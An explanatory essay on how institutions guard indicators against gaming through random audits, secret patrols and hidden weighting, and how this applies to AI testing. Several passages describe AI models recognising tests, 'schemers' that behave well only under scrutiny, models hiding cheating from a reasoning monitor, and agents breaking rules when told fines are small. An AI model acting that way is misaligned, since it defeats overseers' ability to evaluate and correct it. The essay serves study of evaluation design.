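# How institutions protect indicators from gaming, and whether the same remedies work for testing AI

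## Why do indicators stop telling the truth, and what remedies have been tried?

An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands for something harder to measure, as a test score stands for what a pupil has learned. Schools, police forces, factories, environmental regulators and AI companies all depend on indicators. Indicators become less reliable once rewards or penalties depend on them. The No Child Left Behind Act (NCLB), a US federal law signed in 2002, attached sanctions to pupils' results on state tests. Jennings and Bearak, in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, examined each item on mathematics and reading tests from three states. A few of the skills on the official list typically accounted for a large share of the points, while others were consistently missing from the test. Pupils did better on the skills that had earned many points in earlier years, which suggests that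 teachers focused on what was likely to be tested. The evidence is indirect, because it came from test items rather than classrooms. If teachers did teach this way, the scores overstated pupils' knowledge of mathematics in general.

### Campbell's law

The best-known statement of this pattern comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell's mid-1970s paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers call this Campbell's law, but Campbell counted two laws, one that the number becomes false and another that the activity behind the number gets worse.

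Police work supplied an example of both at once. Some American cities judged their police by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could falsify the rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved it, and nobody else kept a list of complaints to compare. But the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose fieldwork Campbell relied on, also found burglars bargaining for lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some they had not committed. Burglars who confessed to more crimes got better deals. The indicator was now affecting sentences, and correcting the police records would not have fixed that.

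Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one anecdote bears directly on remedies. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate precautions and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census and suspected the votes. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently. This is one city, and votes differ from censuses in many other ways, but the example suggests that the stakes attached to a number can matter more than how carefully anyone guards the count.

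Economists have a closely related idea called Goodhart's law. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart suggested that a regularity in past statistics usually breaks down once policymakers try to use it as a guide. He regarded this as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that the most quoted version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's later generalisation. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the original regularity can be genuine and yet depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Campbell similarly thought that achievement tests might well be good indicators so long as teachers were teaching for general competence.

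### Three kinds of gaming

Gaming means improving an indicator without improving what it is meant to measure. People do it in at least three ways, and a remedy for one can do nothing to stop the others.

The mildest form of gaming is to shift effort towards whatever the indicator measures, without falsifying any figures. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, staff held quick, ineffective interviews. When it rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help. Soviet nail factories responded to targets in the same way, making the largest nails they could when the target was set in tons and the smallest when it was set in units.

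A second way is coaching on incidental features of the test, such as its format, its usual wording or the particular questions on it. In Texarkana, in the southern United States, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school and were paid according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. Their defence was that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. Most people found this scandalous, but the line between coaching and cheating is blurry in practice. When Campbell wrote, educators were still arguing over whether tutoring on similar items from other tests was acceptable.

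Falsification changes the record without changing the activity being measured. Police officers did this when they didn't write down complaints, and departments did it when they moved offences into less serious categories during President Nixon's campaign against crime. Campbell read the studies as showing that the campaign had mainly affected the crime statistics.

An independent auditor who compares crime reports with a survey of victims may well catch falsified records. The same auditor would find nothing wrong in the nail factory's records, because the factory did make the nails it reported. Changing test questions every year makes it harder to coach students for the test, but if the questions cover only reading and mathematics, a school still has reason to neglect history. Adding a history test reduces that problem but creates another score that someone could falsify.

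### How AI models come to have indicators of their own

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model useful. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, and the weights are adjusted to make the rewarded kind more likely. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct.

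Developers test a model long before it is finished, typically alternating between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Test results also influence whether and how a model is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, describes testing in seven areas, most of it in-house. It says that outside evaluators' input contributes to the launch decision. After tests on chemical and biological weapons, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as an earlier model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the jump in its capabilities.

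So AI tests carry high stakes, and Campbell's conditions hold. But while a teacher who drills predictable questions has decided to do so, a model can come to game a test without anyone intending it. Training on test results, or choosing between versions of a model by their results, keeps whatever passes, whether or not it passes for good reasons. This is the selection effect. Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who co-wrote a study of failing indicators, compares it to the evolution of peacocks in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). On one theory, large tails began as a useful sign of a fit male, peahens came to prefer them, and the tails grew until they were a burden, without any peacock setting out to cheat. Braganza adds that the quantity an AI system learns to maximise is itself only a stand-in for what its makers want,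 so the problem exists before anyone runs a formal test.

Versions of all three kinds of gaming appear in AI. Developers who repeatedly test and adjust a model gradually fit it to the test, even if no test question enters the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting. Models can also learn the manner of a good answer without the substance, much as coached students learn incidental features of a test. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) observes that a model may say it could be wrong and then go on making assertions just as readily as before.

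The nearest case to falsification is a substitution. In April 2025, Meta entered a model labeled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" in LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head comparison, and it briefly took second place. The ranking was genuine, but it belonged to a model that the public could not download. The Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released was a different model (Ferrara, 2026, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*). LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the submission policy as LMArena expected, and revised the policy.

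### The remedies

Campbell offered some leads but no worked-out remedy. An outside evaluator had uncovered the Texarkana affair, and the Seattle teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later scheme of the same type. Campbell wanted institutions to make such roles permanent. Like many others, he also assumed that several imperfect indicators would do less harm than one, though he noted that an earlier critic, Ridgeway, doubted this. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists secrecy, randomisation, diversification, and choosing the measure only after the work is done. Each has drawbacks. Secrecy, for example, gives candidates for a permanent university post less scope to game the committee's measures, but also some grounds for calling the process unfair.

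The main institutional remedies, with the practices in AI testing that most resemble them, are these:

| Remedy | How it should work | Counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A lottery picks the target, so nobody can know who or what will come up | Sampling a system's real use; deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with a new model to forecast its behaviour after release |
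| Unannounced inspection | The date stays secret, although people notice the visit once it starts | Honeypot evaluation, a planted situation that gives the system an apparently safe chance to misbehave |
| Audit test | A second test with little riding on it checks gains on the test that counts | Held-out evaluation, a test that developers keep out of training and ideally never see |
| Several or changing indicators | Gaming one number no longer pays, or last year's preparation goes stale | Batteries of different tests; benchmarks with fresh questions |
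| Independent inspectors | The people who check do not answer to the people they check | External testing, by people who do not work for the developer |

Low-stakes school tests and held-out AI tests differ in some ways. A low-stakes school test measures accurately because teachers have little reason to prepare for it. A held-out AI test relies on secrecy instead, and its result may matter a great deal. Leaked questions could therefore take away most of the AI test's value, while doing little harm to the school test.

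### Deterring and measuring

Any of these checks can deter people from misbehaving by making them aware that a check may come. It can also measure how people behave when nobody is checking, if what the checker sees is a fair sample. A check's success at deterring is not evidence that it measures well, and American air-quality monitoring shows how much the two can differ.

US counties must keep airborne particles below national limits. Those that exceed the limits face tighter permits for their factories and may lose highway funding. Sampling the air every day costs about $41,000 a year per site, against $21,000 for every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency let many sites use the cheaper schedule and published the calendar in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite observations to compare monitored and unmonitored days around these sites. Particulate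 pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit. There was no gap around sites that sampled daily, and the gap disappeared where a monitor was retired. Local governments were also 10% more likely on monitored days to ask the public to cut pollution.

The schedule deterred pollution on the one day in six that was monitored, and Zou found no sign that polluters made up for it on the other days. The monitors worked properly, and the error came from treating the sixth day as typical of the other five. If *p* is the share of days with monitoring, *c* is pollution on those days and *u* is pollution on the rest, the true average is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*u*, but the monitor records only *c*. With *p* at one sixth, a 1.6% gap between *c* and *u* puts *c* about 1.3% below the true average, which hardly matters. A 7% gap puts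 it almost 6% below, and gaps of that size appeared just when a few per cent could decide whether a county met the limit. As *p* shrinks, the average depends almost entirely on *u*, which nobody has observed. In AI testing *p* is very small, because a released model handles far more conversations than any developer can stage as tests.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and changed the engine's settings while it lasted. A West Virginia University study that measured emissions on the road exposed the deception. Ferrara breaks such a "defeat device" into a means of detecting the test, a concealed change of behaviour, and the better test results that follow, and argues that training can produce all three in an AI system without an engineer putting them there. The definition excludes a model that does worse after release only because the material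 is unfamiliar, since that model is not responding to the test.

A measurement can also go wrong without any cheating. In an experiment that began in New Jersey in 1968, researchers gave poor families a guaranteed income to see whether they would work less. Campbell reported that critics thought the families worked hard because they knew the public was watching. The families also knew that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep their jobs. Even if they weren't trying to mislead anyone, their behavior might not have shown how people would respond to a permanent national scheme.

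A clean result therefore has at least two possible explanations, which the result alone cannot distinguish. The behaviour may be good in general, or it may be good only during checks. For AI, the second explanation has become harder to dismiss, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it is increasingly common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. Much depends on whether those being checked find out before or after they act. A tax auditor who picks a return at random examines figures that the taxpayer has already signed, so that return should resemble the ones that weren't picked. When a restaurant inspector arrives without warning, the staff can still change what they do once they see the inspector.

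## When does an unpredictable check work, and does the reasoning apply to AI?

An unpredictable check works only if it is likely enough to worry about. If taxpayers know that a tax office examines one return in a million, they can cheat on everything with almost no risk, however well the office guards its list. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), the economist Edward Lazear worked out how many checks are enough. He found that with fewer checks, an authority can do better by telling people exactly where it will look.

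### Secret and announced patrols

Lazear's main example is a road of *Z* miles. A driver gains *V* from speeding on a mile and pays a fine of *K* if an officer catches them there. The city has *G* officers, each of whom can watch one mile.

Suppose the police choose their positions at random and keep them secret. The chance that an officer is watching any particular mile is *G*/*Z*, so speeding there costs the driver *KG*/*Z* on average. If that is less than *V*, the driver speeds. Every mile looks the same to the driver, so secret patrols stop speeding either everywhere or nowhere. If the police announce their positions instead, the driver slows down on the *G* miles with an officer (as long as *K* is larger than *V*) and speeds on the remaining *Z* − *G*.

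Secret patrols begin to work when the expected fine per mile, *KG*/*Z*, reaches the gain per mile, *V*. Here *K* is the fine, *G* is the number of officers and *Z* is the length of the road in miles, so the patrols need *G* = *VZ*/*K* officers. A 100-mile road with a fine of 200 and a gain of 10 per mile needs five officers.

| Officers | Average cost of speeding on a mile, if positions are secret | Miles of speeding, secret positions | Miles of speeding, announced positions |
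|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 (less than the gain of 10) | 100 | 96 |
| 6 | 12 (more than the gain of 10) | 0 | 94 |

Announcing the officers' positions makes four miles safer when there are four officers, but when there are six, it leads drivers to speed on 94 miles where they would otherwise have obeyed the limit.

Lazear's example is about deterrence, but it also shows how secrecy affects measurement. Secret patrols give an accurate picture of speeding in both rows. Four officers see speeding wherever they stand, and six see none because there is none. Officers in announced positions never see any speeding, even though drivers speed on more than 90 miles of road elsewhere. So with four officers, announcing their positions is better for road safety than keeping them secret, but the resulting record is worthless as a measure of speeding.

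Lazear found a similar conflict in tax collection. Suppose a taxpayer owes 10 on each of 100 items, the fine for cheating on an item is 200, and the tax office can audit four items. If the office keeps its choice of items secret, the taxpayer cheats on everything and pays about 800 in fines. If it announces the four items, the taxpayer pays the 40 owed on them and cheats on the rest. Secrecy deters no cheating here but brings in 20 times as much money. Someone who tests an AI system to find bad behaviour is in much the same position as this tax office, because a test can catch such behaviour even when it doesn't deter it.

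The police can also announce part of the plan. On the July 4 weekend of 2004, the California Highway Patrol told television stations that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80, without saying exactly where. If *G* officers hide somewhere within an announced stretch of *L* miles, the average penalty for speeding there is *KG*/*L*. Four officers on the road above could therefore deter speeding on any stretch shorter than 80 miles, rather than on four miles or none.

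In the fuller analysis, *V* varies between people and tasks, and the best policy depends on how it varies. Lazear applied this to exams, where *V* is the effort of learning something. If most of the material is hard for most pupils, the teacher should announce what will be tested, since otherwise they may not study at all. If learning is easy, the teacher should say only that anything on the syllabus may be tested. Primary schools do announce the words for spelling tests, while graduate students may be told only the general subject.

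Concentrating checks can work on groups of people as well as stretches of road. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) imagine 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they pick at random, nobody is certain to be caught, and 50 people commit crimes. If they openly check everyone with brown eyes, who make up half of each group, only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes commit crimes. The scheme depends on people being unable to leave the group being checked. People can't easily change their eye colour, but drivers can take another road, and an AI agent with several tools or accounts may likewise be able to switch to one that isn't checked.

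In the formula, a larger fine reduces the number of officers needed. With a fine of 300 instead of 200, four officers would be enough to make secret patrols work. But the formula assumes that the size of the fine doesn't affect secrecy, and in practice a larger fine can undo it. Lazear pointed out that people with more at stake try harder to find out what the inspectors will check. He had teachers and pupils in mind, and thought this made high-stakes tests more like announced patrols than secret ones, even if nobody announces anything.

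### Hiding which task will be rewarded

Institutions can also keep secret how much each part of a job will count. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this argument holds.

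In the model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. The worker finds one of them easier, but the employer doesn't know which. If both pay the same published rate, the worker does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would help if the employer knew which it was. Letting the worker choose between two contracts, one favouring each task, doesn't help, because the worker can pick the one that pays more for the task they already prefer.

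The proposed solution is to toss a coin to decide which of the two tasks counts more toward the worker's pay, and to keep the result from the worker until the work is done. A worker who neglects either task then risks low pay, so one who dislikes risk will spread their effort across both.

A simple case is one in which the coin picks a single task and the employer pays only for that. Someone who has done more of the easier task earns less if the coin picks the harder one, which is also when an extra dollar would be worth most to them. They let the gap between their two efforts widen until this extra value just offsets the extra trouble of the harder task. In the mathematics of Ederer and colleagues, that happens when

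*e*^(*rβd*) = *λ*, or *d* = ln(*λ*)/(*rβ*),

where *d* is the gap in effort, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *β* is the rate of pay, and *λ* is how many times more costly the harder task is. Take a harder task that costs 1.5 times as much and a pay rate of 1. If *r* is 8, the worker puts in about 0.19 units of effort on the easier task and 0.14 on the harder one. If *r* is 4, the split is 0.22 to 0.12. At *r* = 1 the worker ignores the harder task completely, just as they would if the employer had published the rates.

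The coin toss has a price. Workers who dislike risk want higher pay for putting up with it, and sometimes the employer would do better with an open scheme. Ederer and colleagues prove that this is so if any of the following is true:

- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier, and so can openly pay more for the other one.
- The worker finds both tasks equally hard, and so has no reason to neglect either. (There is an exception when the errors in measuring the two tasks are perfectly correlated, in which case the two schemes come out equal.)
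- The worker doesn't dislike risk enough to put any effort into the harder task.
- The employer's wish for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference for one task.

Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, when the worker strongly dislikes risk and performance is easy to measure accurately, or when the measurement errors on the two tasks are small or move together. Even then, the employer has to value balanced effort across the tasks enough to pay for it.

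### Do AI models weigh penalties?

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI by recommending random audits of AI agents, partly so that they do not learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. But Lazear's drivers and the worker with two tasks foresee a penalty, dislike it, and have to act before they know whether or where a check will fall. The same may not be true of an AI model. The worker also has to dislike uncertainty itself, whereas the drivers only compare averages.

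Some models do respond to penalties they read about. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked an environmental certificate that state regulations required. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. When the instructions stated the requirement but mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time.

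The researchers then added to the instructions that a random audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The company would save the same amount by breaking the rule, so an assistant that cared only about money would break it unless an audit was certain. Five models still complied every time. Gemini 3 Flash complied in only 34% of runs, but returned to 100% when the instructions described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine.

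Lazear's formula predicts Gemini's recovery but not its initial fall. In the formula, a small fine at worst has no effect, but here it was worse than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. If some AI agents reason the same way, telling them that checks are rare could do more harm than not mentioning checks. The individual percentages are rough, since each comes from at most 25 runs. The company would have paid the fine, so the experiment is evidence about how models weigh their employer's costs, and only indirectly about whether they mind penalties of their own.

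Other experiments have mixed results. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol switched its choice at a payoff setting of 0.330, very close to the 0.350 at which a perfectly calculating agent would switch. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute tokens and can punish each other. The option to punish raises people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but it slightly lowered those of AI players, whatever the size of the model.

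There is also some reason to doubt that models treat the odds of a penalty and its size as interchangeable. For Lazear's drivers, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the number of officers. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), models could inspect for danger before going ahead with a task. OpenAI's o3 inspected 15% of the time when the possible harm was negligible and 89% when it was severe. Changing the stated probability of harm moved inspection rates by no more than 21 percentage points in any model. These were harms to others, so the result may not carry over to penalties on the model. If it does, rare checks with severe consequences would influence these models more than frequent checks with mild ones.

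The obvious penalties for the model itself are retraining and a decision not to release it. These matter to a model only if it has aims that they would frustrate. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses the word "schemer" for an AI that wants influence after release because influence would help it achieve some further goal. A schemer has a lot to lose from failing a test, so Lazear's reasoning could apply to it quite well if it can't tell tests from real use.

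Tests may still be too rare to deter a schemer. A schemer that can't tell tests from real opportunities should hold back if *KG*/*Z* exceeds *V*, where *G*/*Z* is now the share of its opportunities that are tests. If one opportunity in 10,000 is a test, being caught has to be more than 10,000 times as bad for the schemer as one successful act is good. Ordinary conversations vastly outnumber tests, so the share could easily be that small for everyday misbehaviour. It might be much larger for rare and serious misbehaviour. For instance, real chances to steal a company's model weights seldom arise, and developers could in principle stage a larger number of fake ones.

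All of this depends on the schemer not recognising the tests, and models increasingly do recognise them. A schemer that always knows when it is being tested can behave well only during tests, just as a driver who has heard the patrol announcement can obey the law only on the few miles with an officer. The developer then gets a clean record.

### Penalties without foresight

A model may also behave well without weighing the consequences, because reinforcement learning has made good behaviour more common. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in this limited sense, to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards.

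Their formula has the same form as Lazear's. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, checks some of the answers. Training pushes the solver towards good answers if *pR* is larger than Ω, where *p* is the chance of an audit, *R* is the difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one that the auditor catches, and Ω is the solver's gain from answering badly. With *R* at 200 and Ω at 10, the break-even audit rate is 5%, the same as five officers on 100 miles of road.

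Lazear's driver slows down on hearing about the fine, perhaps without ever paying one. Despite the resemblance, a model that doesn't think ahead changes only when training applies the penalty and adjusts its weights, usually many times over. Warning such a model about audits would achieve nothing. Auditing it after release would also achieve nothing unless someone used the results to retrain it.

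On the other hand, good habits from training may outlast the audits. A driver who learns that the police have gone home can speed without being caught, but a model that never considered the chance of being caught has no reason to change its behaviour when the audits stop. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a related possibility, in which training penalises a form of cheating a few times early on and the model never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have been rewarded. But it is hard to tell which habit the model has acquired, because "don't cheat" and "don't cheat when the task looks like a training exercise" earn the same rewards as long as every task looks like a training exercise.

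Unlike Lazear, Agarwal and colleagues also consider that auditors need a reason to keep auditing. Once the solver behaves well, checking it takes effort and finds little, so an auditor that learns from its own rewards checks less. Bad answers then become rewarding again. With fixed rewards, the two models don't settle into a state where the solver steadily behaves well and the auditor no longer audits. So the researchers wrote a program that kept changing both models' rewards as they learned.

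They tried this on a small coding model that could either attempt a programming problem or decline it. The share of problems on which it gave a wrong solution fell from 62% to 29%, while under fixed rewards it stayed at about 60%. Part of the improvement came from greater caution. On a separate set of problems, the model gave fewer wrong solutions than a version trained with simple fixed rewards, but it also declined more often and solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that audits can improve a model's behaviour even if the model has no fear of punishment.

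### Selection without deterrence

Tests can improve the average quality of AI models without changing any model, because selection alone can be enough. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), for example, describes training loops that carry the rewarded copies of a model into the next round and drop the rest. A driving examiner who fails bad drivers makes the roads safer in the same way, even if no candidate drives differently because of the exam.

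Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Fifty always behave well, 40 always behave badly, and ten are test-sensitive, meaning they behave well only when they recognise a test. The developer gives all of them a test that is easy to recognise. The 40 bad models fail and the other 60 pass. Of those 60, 50 are good (83%), up from 50% before the test. But if the developer repeats the test a thousand times, the same 60 models will pass each time, and the share of good models among them will stay at 83%.

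Now suppose that the test-sensitive models miss the signs of a test half the time, and that each miss is independent of the others. About half of them fail each round, so after five rounds fewer than one of the original ten is likely to remain, and a model that has passed all five has a better than 99% chance of being good. In general, if a test-sensitive model recognises each test with probability *s*, the share of good models among those that pass *n* tests is about

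50/(50 + 10*s*ⁿ).

| How test-sensitive models recognise tests | Good models after one pass | Good models after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 83% | 83% |
| Nine times in ten, independently | 85% | 89% |
| Half the time, independently | 91% | 99% |
| Half of the models every time, the other half never | 91% | 91% |

The last row is the worrying case. Recognition fails half the time on any single test, as in the row above, but always in the same five models. The first test removes those five, and the next four tests remove none. Much the same would happen if all five tests shared a flaw that gave them away, such as an implausible company name, because a model that noticed it once would probably notice it again. In either case, a developer who reported five passes would have no more evidence than a single pass provides.

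Even with independent misses, the result is quite sensitive to *s*. If models recognise nine tests in ten, it takes 29 passes to raise the share of good models to 99%. The result is also sensitive to the starting mix, which I invented for the example.

If ten models were good, 50 bad and 40 test-sensitive, a model that passed the recognisable test would have only a 20% chance of being good. Nobody knows the real proportions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them. If so, the proportions may depend a good deal on the kinds of characters in the training data.

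"Test-sensitive" also covers models with very different motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on schemers, stresses that motives which produce identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour after release. A model that has picked up a collection of narrow habits might do worse on unfamiliar work, while a schemer might try to disable its overseers. It also concedes that the approach leaves out how a model's motives might change as it reflects on them, which could matter more than selection does.

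### When failures go back into training

The example assumed that the developer throws away every model that fails. Developers seldom have 100 finished models to choose from, and a failed test usually leads to more training. Suppose the developer retrains the 40 models that failed until they pass the recognisable test, and that half of them become good while the other half only learn to recognise the test. All 100 models now pass, and 70 of them are good. The developer has 20 more good models than before, but a pass is weaker evidence, because the chance that a passing model is good has dropped from 83% to 70%. To keep it at 83%, retraining would have to make five out of every six of the failed models good.

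Retraining can also make later tests less reliable. If the models that used to recognize half the tests learn to recognize nine in ten, five passes give 89% confidence instead of 99%. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that developers who train a model on material very similar to their tests may give it a separate drive to behave well in tests, or make it better at noticing them. The paper suggests that this happened to some extent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

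The best-known experiment on this problem used a model's written reasoning as the check. Many models reason in text before they answer, and that text sometimes contains an explicit plan to cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a second model could catch a good deal of cheating by reading this text. They then added a training penalty for bad intentions stated in the reasoning. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model learned to leave its intentions out of the text and kept cheating.

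The penalty changed what the monitor could see, but the model still cheated. The monitor had often caught the cheating before, and it now lost much of its value. Developers who want to keep learning from a model's reasoning therefore have a reason not to penalise what they find there, even though this leaves some plainly bad intentions uncorrected for now.

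## Did random audits and surprise inspections change behaviour?

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery to choose which towns to audit. Towns spend large federal grants with little supervision, and common frauds include fake receipts, inflated invoices and payments to firms that exist only on paper. When the lottery picks a town, the federal comptroller's office sends 10 to 15 auditors for a week or two. They examine how the town spent federal money over the previous three or four years, publish their findings, and pass them to the police, prosecutors and courts.

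The chance of an audit averages 1.3% per lottery, but over a mayor's four-year term it is 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state. Mayors can't estimate their odds confidently because the number of lotteries depends on the federal budget and has ranged from one to seven a year.

### What an earlier audit did to Brazilian mayors

The lottery sometimes picks the same town twice, and *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) uses this to measure the effect of an earlier audit. Within each lottery from July 2006 to March 2013, the study compared towns on their first audit with towns that had been audited before. Auditors found about 8% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited towns. They found no clear difference in mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or badly stored food, which suggests that mayors became more careful about stealing but no better at administration.

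The saving came to about 355,000 reais a year for an average town. That is modest compared with the 15 million reais such a town received each year, and officials were diverting about 30% of the money that auditors examined. The 8% figure excludes any effect that knowing about the lottery had on all mayors, because those in both groups knew about it and the comparison could only detect differences between the groups.

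News of audits also reduced corruption in towns that hadn't had one. Each audited neighbour reduced a town's corruption by 7.5% if the town had an AM radio station and by 10.4% if it had local television. Towns without local media showed no effect. After police arrested the mayor of Satubinha in 2010, an activist blog reported that the mayor of neighbouring São Bento had left in a small plane, afraid of being arrested next.

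Mayors had good reason to fear the courts. An earlier audit raised a town's chance of later legal action (a police crackdown on corruption or the conviction of a mayor) by 20%, or about 30 extra cases on top of 140. To separate this fear from fear of the voters, Avis and colleagues built a mathematical model in which mayors learn about the risk of an audit from experience. For mayors in their second and last term, who can't stand again, the model reduces to

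*e* = 1/(8*g*) − 1, with *g* = 0.0245 + 0.0052*q*.

Here *q* is the mayor's estimate of the chance of an audit during a term, *g* measures how readily corruption leads to legal action, and *e* is the mayor's effort to steal, on a scale where a drop of 0.01 means about 1% fewer corrupt acts. The 8 comes from penalties the researchers assumed.

Suppose a mayor starts by estimating the chance of an audit at 15%. In the model, seeing one audit raises that estimate to about 19%, while a term without one lowers it to about 14%. With those two values, the formula gives nearly 5% fewer corrupt acts after an audit than after a term without one, even though the real chance of an audit is the same.

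Across all mayors, Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption. That leaves roughly 28% for elections, which can reduce corruption by making mayors worry about losing votes or by letting voters remove the worst offenders. Second-term mayors responded to an earlier audit about as much as first-term mayors did, which also suggests that elections mattered less than legal consequences. But the estimates are imprecise and could easily have missed a moderate electoral effect.

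A more serious doubt is whether the mayors stole less or just hid it better. Auditors counted the corrupt acts, so the results leave out anything they missed. If mayors had learned to hide theft, one might expect them to switch from one type of fraud to another, to move spending into sectors where fraud is harder to see, or to look cleaner when auditors returned to the same sectors. Avis and colleagues found none of these patterns, although they could not rule out concealment entirely. Concealment would have been difficult because mayors didn't know which programmes the next audit would cover.

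### A certain audit in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured theft without relying on the auditors. The experiment covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. Typically, the government gave a village about $8,800 for such work, and state auditors checked about 4% of the projects. After the villages received their grants, but before they started building, Olken told some of them, chosen at random, that auditors would certainly come.

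When the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to measure the materials. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears in honest construction.

About 28% of the spending on the main items was missing in villages with the usual 4% risk of an audit, compared with 19% in villages expecting one. Most of Olken's estimates of the reduction are eight or nine percentage points, though one is about five. Officials in both groups reported prices accurately and cheated on quantities, which are harder for an outsider to verify.

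The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did on site. Villages that had a first audit during construction did not differ significantly from those still waiting for theirs when the engineers came.

Meanwhile, family members of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road project in audited villages than in others, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. The average likelihood across all households was 30%. Olken found some signs of favouritism, such as relatives getting more of the better-paid jobs, though officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. The auditors examined accounts and construction and did not ask who was related to whom.

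In Brazil the opposite happened. *Audits and Government Hiring Practices* (Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier, 2020) compared 471 towns audited in the lottery's first years with nearly 5,000 that were not. Audited towns later had about 12% fewer employees hired at the mayor's discretion, without a civil service exam, and about 6% fewer employees overall, with no measurable loss of public services. Here too, hiring was outside the auditors' main task, which was to track federal grants.

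One possible explanation is that the Indonesian officials knew more about the audits in advance. Their villages received a letter describing what the audit would cover, so they could tell what it would leave out. Brazilian mayors faced a random selection of projects and had less idea where it was safe to misbehave. This explanation fits Lazear's argument about announced patrols, but it remains a guess because the two programmes differed in many other ways, including the risk of prosecution.

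### What a known timetable costs

*Does Exposing Corrupt Politicians Reduce Corruption?* (Bobonis and Cámara Fuertes, 2009) reports that Puerto Rico has routinely audited its local governments since the 1950s and gives the findings to the press. Some towns' reports come out shortly before an election, and others come out shortly after. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found considerably less corruption in towns whose reports came out before the election. Mayors in those towns also won re-election more often. In later audits, however, the same towns were no less corrupt than the rest.

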